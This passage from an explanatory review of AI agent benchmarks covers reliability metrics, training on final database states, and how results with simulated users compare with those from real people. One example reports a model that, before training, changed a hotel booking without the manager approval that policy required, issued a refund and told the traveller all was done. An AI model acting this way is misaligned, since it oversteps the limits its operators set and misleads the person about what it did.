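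$$\text{pass@}k=\frac1M\sum_{x}\big[1-(1-\theta_x)^k\big],\qquad \text{pass}^k=\frac1M\sum_{x}\theta_x^{\,k}.$$

Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts, averaged over the tasks, and pass^k is the chance that all $k$ attempts succeed. They are equal when $k$ is 1.

If Claude Opus 5 had a 66.5% chance on every task, it would complete a given task twenty times in a row with a probability of $0.665^{20}$, or about 0.03%. It would then probably not manage this on any of the 507 tasks, but it did so on 241. Its successes and failures therefore cluster by task: it can do some tasks almost every time and others almost never. The table sorts the tasks by how many of the twenty attempts succeeded:

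| Model | Successful attempts (%) | Tasks: all 20 succeeded | Tasks: some succeeded | Tasks: none succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5 | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4 | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9 | 82 | 358 | 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3 | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4 | 68 | 408 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7 | 38 | 415 | 54 |

Kimi-K3 is less dependable than Opus 5 mainly because its results vary on more tasks. Kimi-K3 had mixed results on 408 tasks and Opus 5 on only 160, but their success rates on those tasks were similar, at about 55% for Kimi-K3 and 60% for Opus 5. Kimi-K3 also solved 94% of all tasks at least once, more than any other model. So it may have learned how to do nearly all of this work from the 51 million sandboxes, but it did not learn to do it consistently.

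The paper's abstract compares a pass^20 of 47.53% for Opus 5 with 17.60% for Kimi-K3, but the two figures appear to be calculated differently. The Opus 5 figure is the share of tasks it solved in all twenty attempts, 241 out of 507. The Kimi-K3 figure raises each task's observed success rate to the 20th power and averages the results, so a task solved nineteen times counts as $0.95^{20}$, or 0.36, instead of zero. Kimi-K3 scores 13.4% when calculated the same way as Opus 5.

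GPT-6 Astra succeeded about as often as Kimi-K3 overall, yet it completed 231 tasks every time and failed 147 every time. It may have been unable to do those 147, or it may have consistently read a policy in a way that is scored as wrong, since each task accepts only one final state. Li and colleagues tried to exclude tasks with several defensible outcomes, but their selection can't completely rule out the second explanation.

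OpenAI's newer models have not improved steadily on this test either. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the share of successful attempts fell with each model, while the number of tasks completed on every attempt first fell and then nearly tripled. The settings may explain part of this. Li and colleagues ran most of the hosted models at medium reasoning effort and allowed at most 4,096 tokens per response, which could hold back a model that benefits from longer reasoning.

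### Rewarding the final state

A check on the database can also supply the reward for reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues used it to train Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, with GRPO. They gathered tasks that were not in the benchmark, had the original model try each one several times, and kept 187 that it completed sometimes but not always, since the others give GRPO no training signal. The model talked to a simulated user and used the tools just as in the test. It got a reward of 1 if the final state of the database was right and 0 otherwise. Each of the 50 training steps used eight attempts at each of 18 tasks, or about 7,200 conversations in total.

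In one test task from *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026), a traveller asks to change a \$1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a cheaper room, and company policy requires a manager's approval first. In 15 of 20 attempts before training, the model made the change without approval, refunded the money and told the traveller that everything was done. After training, it left the booking unchanged in all 20 attempts.

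These are the results for the whole benchmark:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 51.7% | 60.8% |
| Tasks completed in all 20 attempts | 38 | 107 |
| Tasks completed at least once | 453 | 446 |

The model became much more consistent but showed no sign of learning to do more tasks. The fall from 453 to 446 is small enough to be chance. The narrowing that was a drawback in the "try again" experiments is useful here, because a business wants the agent to follow the correct procedure every time.

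It is less certain how far the skill carries over to other kinds of tasks. PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), a Korean summary of the work, points out that the developers' blog post describes the benchmark as different in kind from the training tasks, while the notes published with the code describe it as new tasks from the same fields of work. The 187 training tasks aren't public, so outsiders can't check which description is right.

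Practice also helped most where a model already had some success. A smaller Qwen model with nine billion parameters, trained similarly, improved from 20% to 42% on the shop's tasks but only from 1.2% to 2.4% on the bank's.

### Everyday errands and long software projects

The Thinkingbox tasks come with a detailed policy and orderly records. ShellBench, which the OpenClaw Foundation released in November 2026, is closer to the way people hand over everyday work. In each task, an agent gets a short request and a messy collection of emails, calendar exports, spreadsheets and receipts. The foundation tested 13 models on 100 such tasks. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*, reports that GPT-6 Astra did best with 62.5%, just ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol with 61.4%.

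In about half of the failures, the agent left out information the user needed, and in 87% of those cases it had already found that information. Thinkingbox mostly can't detect this weakness because it rarely checks what the agent tells the user.

Astra's results also varied between repetitions. Rubio-Licht reports a success rate of 75% in one test and 49% after two repetitions. This most likely means that Astra completed 75% of the tasks at least once in three tries and 49% in all three. If every attempt had an independent 62.5% chance of success, those figures would be about 95% and 24%, so on this reading its successes were concentrated in certain tasks here as well.

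Progress has been fastest on long software tasks. The evaluator METR measures a model's time horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

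A 27-hour task has many steps, each of which depends on the results of earlier ones. No model could complete one if every step carried a fixed and sizeable risk of an uncorrected mistake, so these models must either make very few mistakes or correct them. But a time horizon at 50% success doesn't show how dependable a model is. A model could reach it by completing the same half of the tasks every time or by having an even chance on each one, and the second kind of model would be much harder to work with.

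### How much of the progress comes from multi-turn training?

The best evidence comes from comparisons that keep the underlying model the same. Qwen3.8-27B became more reliable after 50 training steps on whole interactions, which a larger model or a better set-up can't explain. *Deep, evolving environments for computer-use agents* describes a similar result for agents that operate ordinary applications through the screen. A nine-billion-parameter model's score rose from 36.5% to 67.1% after training in twelve simulated applications, and reinforcement learning improved on imitation alone.

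DeepSeek's V4-Flash is a larger example. *DeepSeek Retrained V4-Flash Beats Its Flagship Pro on Nine Agent Benchmarks* reports that DeepSeek kept the same base model and repeated only the post-training, and one test score rose from 7.3 to 54.4. So the ability to act as an agent depends heavily on post-training. But the new post-training may have differed from the old in many ways, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning over many turns.

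None of these comparisons includes a second copy of the model given the same amount of extra single-turn training. Klissarov and colleagues did include one in their tutoring experiment, where only the multi-turn practice raised the scores. Together, these results fit the weak form of the thesis and make it likely that agent training has caused a good part of the recent progress.

Comparisons between model generations are much weaker evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 32% of its Thinkingbox attempts and Opus 5 in 67%, but Anthropic may have changed the model's size, data and training all at once. The set-up also affects scores. Microsoft first published a score of 38% for Opus 4.6, on the same number of tasks and attempts. With about 10,000 attempts each time, a six-point difference is too large to be luck, so the way the model was run probably changed.

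The program that connects a model to its tools can affect its score a lot or hardly at all. In ARC-AGI-3, preserving GPT-6 Astra's reasoning between moves added 36 points. In ShellBench, the four open-source programs did only slightly better than Anthropic's Claude Code.

### Are these agents interacting with people?

Even the tests with a simulated customer consist mostly of interaction with software. To check the quality of the simulated user, Li and colleagues sampled 1,000 conversations from each of 15 models. In 39% of them, the simulated user sent no messages after the opening request. Claude Opus 5 made about ten tool calls per task but received only 527 messages after the opening requests in its 1,000 conversations, or about one for every two tasks. The full benchmark probably involves even less conversation, because the sample left out cases in which no model had received a reply.

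GLM-5.1 received 2,762 messages from the user, five times as many as Opus 5, but succeeded half as often. An agent can often look up a fact instead of asking the user for it, and the best agents seem to do this well. This skill is different from finding out what a person wants when no database contains the answer.

The simulated customer is also unusually easy to deal with. He never changes his goal, misremembers a fact or loses patience, and he has no reason to hide anything. None of these tests includes anyone like the caterer in the earlier example, who won't disclose his lowest price. Some of what agents learn from software may still carry over to dealings with people. Agents have done fairly well on software tasks when the user changes the request, and putting a negotiation into the form of tool calls improved two models' bargaining, though the sellers in that experiment were also simulated.

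## Do results with simulated users hold for real people?

In much of the research on conversation, a language model plays the user. When people replace the simulated user, success rates usually fall, by between 5 and 26 percentage points in three studies from 2026. One model that learned to collaborate with a simulated user also worked better with people. But nobody seems to have repeated the sharded test with human users.

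### Too articulate or too passive

A simulated user can be easier to help than a person. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had people and language models play the same customers in tau-bench, a customer service test. In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, the person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", and later couldn't say which order it was. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, volunteered that it had forgotten the order number, and finished in three turns, while the person took eight.

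Simulated users can also accept obvious mistakes. In another task, the customer wanted to change a trip from New York to Chicago. When the agent pointed out that one reservation was for a trip between Seattle and Dallas, the simulated customer apologised and asked it to add three bags to that reservation anyway. A real person given the same task rejected a wrong booking, writing "Wrong reservation" twice.

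An articulate customer tends to raise the agent's score. A passive customer can lower it by letting the agent change the wrong booking, or raise it if the score depends on how satisfied the customer sounds.

Sharded tests deliberately make the simulated user passive. Handa and Azad, for example, told theirs not to be proactive. In Laban and colleagues' pastry problem, a model invented details. A person might object to that, but a passive simulated user is unlikely to.

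### Medical advice for 1,298 people

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomised study with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common illnesses and agreed on the best response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant medical conditions. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, choosing a response and naming the medical conditions that led to that choice.

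Three groups used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines or trusted websites. Each group supplied 600 answers. Bean and colleagues also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. These are the percentages of cases with at least one relevant condition:

| Where the condition appeared | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
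|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from the model alone | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| Conversation with a participant | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5 | under 34.5 | under 34.5 |

The control group was better at naming a relevant condition than the participants with a model. Its odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high, which implies a rate of at most about 48%. All four groups chose the correct response about equally often, 43% of the time overall, while the models alone averaged 56%.

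The table shows a drop of about 26 points before the model had mentioned any relevant condition, and a further drop of at least 34 points between the conversation and the participant's answer.

Participants contributed to the earlier loss by leaving out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant began by giving only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model. But patients often don't know which symptoms matter, and doctors are trained to find out, so a lack of questions from the model also contributes to the loss.

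The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. In two conversations, the model started with a correct answer and added wrong ones when the participant gave more details.

It is harder to say whether the models or the participants were responsible for the later loss. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants named 1.3, of which 39% were relevant, so they did little better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. They failed to recognise the best suggestions, but the models had also mixed those with worse ones. The scoring may also exaggerate the loss, because an answer needed only one relevant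 condition to count as correct, and a model that lists several has more chances than a participant who names one.

Bean and colleagues then had GPT-4o play the patients in 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right response 57.3% of the time, both well above the human results.

Simulated patients were also a poor guide to which scenarios people would find difficult. When a scenario scored ten points higher with simulated patients, it scored only two or three points higher with people, on average, for choosing the right response. For naming conditions, the two sets of scores were unrelated. These estimates are rough because they rest on ten scenarios per model. The simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right response or none did.

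Scores on medical exam questions predicted the human results no better. The models sometimes scored above 80% on questions about a condition while participants using them scored below 20% on the matching scenario. This is strong evidence that skill at answering complete questions doesn't guarantee success with people. However, all three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking about symptoms that users leave out.

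### People as customers

Zhou, Sun and colleagues tested a more recent agent, GPT-5.2, with 451 people on 165 tau-bench tasks. It succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often when most general-purpose language models played the customer, with rates of up to 77.8%. It succeeded less often than with people when the customer was played by one of four models specially trained to imitate users or human conversation, probably because these models were bad at following the role-play instructions.

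People wrote much more tersely than the simulators. Of their messages, 29% had three words or fewer, compared with 1% for GPT-4o, and 15% were polite, compared with 49%. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. Telling GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration lowered its overall similarity to people on 50 tasks from 71 to 65 on a 100-point index.

The true gap may be larger than these figures. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to discard conversations in which participants played their role badly, which probably removed some confused or careless customers.

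Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found a smaller average gap. Their agent was GPT-4o, working on 18 of tau-bench's shop tasks, and it succeeded 45.2% of the time with participants from the United States and 50.0% with simulated customers. But this average conceals larger errors in opposite directions. To measure them, they sorted the tasks into six levels by how often the agent had succeeded with simulated customers, and calculated

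$$\text{ECE}=\sum_i w_i\,|h_i-s_i|,$$

where $h_i$ is the success rate with people at level $i$, $s_i$ the rate with simulated customers, and $w_i$ the share of human conversations at that level. The result, called the expected calibration error, was 15 points. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, the agent succeeded with only 39% of people. On tasks where it had failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded with 31%.

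Selection probably explains part of the second difference. If an agent's real chance of success on a task is 20%, it will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so the lowest group probably includes some tasks the agent could sometimes complete.

The causes of failure differed too. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with real people. The agent alone was to blame in 49% of the simulated conversations but only 24% of the human ones, where the customer was usually the source of the problem. A developer who looked only at simulations might therefore fix how the agent uses its tools and neglect how it handles misunderstandings.

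The agent also succeeded with a larger share of the study's Standard American English speakers (51%) than of its African American Vernacular English speakers (39%). Testing with one standard simulated customer can't show this difference.

| Study and measure | With people (%) | With simulated users (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues, relevant condition | under 34.5 | 60.7 |
| Bean and colleagues, right response | about 43 | 57.3 |
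| Zhou and colleagues, customer service | 63.6 | up to 77.8 |
| Seshadri and colleagues, shop tasks (US) | 45.2 | 50.0 |

### Do simulators rank models correctly?

A simulator that exaggerates every model's score by the same amount still puts them in the right order. Let $h_A$ and $h_B$ be the success rates of two models with people, and $b_A$ and $b_B$ the points that the simulator adds to each. If A is better with people, it stays ahead in simulation only when

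$$h_A-h_B \;>\; b_B-b_A.$$

Suppose model A asks good questions and succeeds with 70% of real people, while model B rarely asks and succeeds with 64%. A simulated customer who volunteers everything might add 4 points to A's score and 13 to B's, putting B ahead by 77 to 74. Using an articulate simulator is therefore most likely to produce the wrong ranking when models differ in how well they draw information out of people.

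Neither customer service study can test this, because each used only one agent with human customers. But Seshadri and colleagues showed that the choice of simulator affects the score. With the same GPT-4o agent on all 115 shop tasks, the success rate was 67% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 76% when Sonnet 4.5 did. Scores obtained with different simulators are therefore hard to compare.

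Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) compared nine assistants in *SimulatorArena*. They collected 909 conversations in which people worked with one of the assistants on mathematics problems or documents and then rated it. They repeated these conversations with simulated users and had GPT-4o rate the assistants. They then averaged both sets of ratings by model and by difficulty or document type. With a basic simulator, the correlation between the averages from people and GPT-4o was 0.61 for mathematics and 0.55 for documents. It rose to 0.77 and 0.70 when the simulator also got a profile of the individual user's habits and preferences.

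Simulators can therefore give a useful rough ranking, though these correlations may overstate their accuracy. Dou and colleagues based each profile on the same conversation the simulator then had to repeat, so a profile could contain clues about how well the assistant had done. On documents, people also rated all the models about equally except for the weak Phi-3 models, so the correlation there may mostly reflect spotting very weak assistants, which is easier than ranking several good ones.

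Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested that first problem in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*. They made a user's dissatisfaction with the original agent a permanent trait of the simulated user, who then stayed critical even when a new agent did good work. This distorted the ranking of the agents. In another experiment, they told the simulated user to favour one agent, which also changed the ranking. None of four existing methods for checking simulators detected this bias, and some even gave higher scores to simulated users who were told to approve broken work.

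They also compared six simulators on 351 real sessions in which people built things such as apps and games with an agent. The simulator that best reproduced the ranking from real users' reactions was not the one that behaved most like them. A realistic style therefore doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. In *SWE-Together* (2026), for instance, four annotators mistook the simulated user of a coding agent for the real one in 46% of comparisons, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This doesn't establish that agents would succeed equally often with simulated and real users.

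Training may improve simulators. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that trained simulators' ratings of the SimulatorArena conversations agreed with human ratings more closely than the ratings of simulators that were only prompted.

### Does practice with simulated users help real ones?

Wu and colleagues trained CollabLLM, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, using only a simulated user, and rewarded replies for their effect on the rest of the conversation. They then tested it with 201 people recruited online. Each person wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with an anonymous assistant, which was CollabLLM, the original Llama or the original Llama prompted to ask questions.

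Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM, and people spent 10.4% less time than with the original model and 15.6% less than with the prompted version, which one participant criticised for asking "the same questions over and over". With CollabLLM, 57% of participants rated their document in the top band, 9 to 10, compared with 39% for the original.

This is good evidence that training with an imperfect simulator can give an assistant a skill that helps real people. The simulator was instructed to start with vague requests and make occasional mistakes, which may have contributed to the result. But the participants judged their own documents, and they had to complete at least eight exchanges. This minimum favours an assistant that asks useful questions, since one that wrote a good document immediately would still have had to continue the conversation.

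A much smaller study, *CollabBench* (2026), found an effect in the same direction. Fifteen people worked with versions of Qwen2.5-7B, and the versions trained for collaboration needed fewer steps than the original. A version trained without the part of the reward that concerned the user's feelings was about as efficient, but participants found it cold.

### Which findings rest on simulation alone?

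The size of the loss in sharded conversations is the most important result that hasn't been tested with real people. Later experiments, such as those of Zheng and colleagues, also used a language model as the user. Wu and colleagues came closest to a human test by telling participants to share their notes gradually instead of pasting them in all at once. But no group gave the assistant all its notes in one message, so we can't tell from the study how much gradual sharing lowered performance. The loss could be smaller with real people, because they may object when the assistant makes a wrong assumption. But Chen and colleagues point out that real users sometimes give contradictory or partly incorrect details, which could make the loss larger.

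The finding that a model's own earlier replies can mislead it depends less on the simulator. When Zheng and colleagues deleted those replies, accuracy rose even though the user's messages stayed the same, so an unrealistic user can't explain the rise. The effect could still differ in size with messages from real people.

Shaikh and colleagues used conversations with real users, rather than simulated ones, to measure how rarely models ask follow-up questions and to estimate how often users correct them.

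The results on bargaining and persuasion are much less certain to hold for real people, because the opponents were nearly always other models. One of the negotiators that Wang and colleagues trained did much worse against an unfamiliar model, and people may differ from its training partner even more than that model did.
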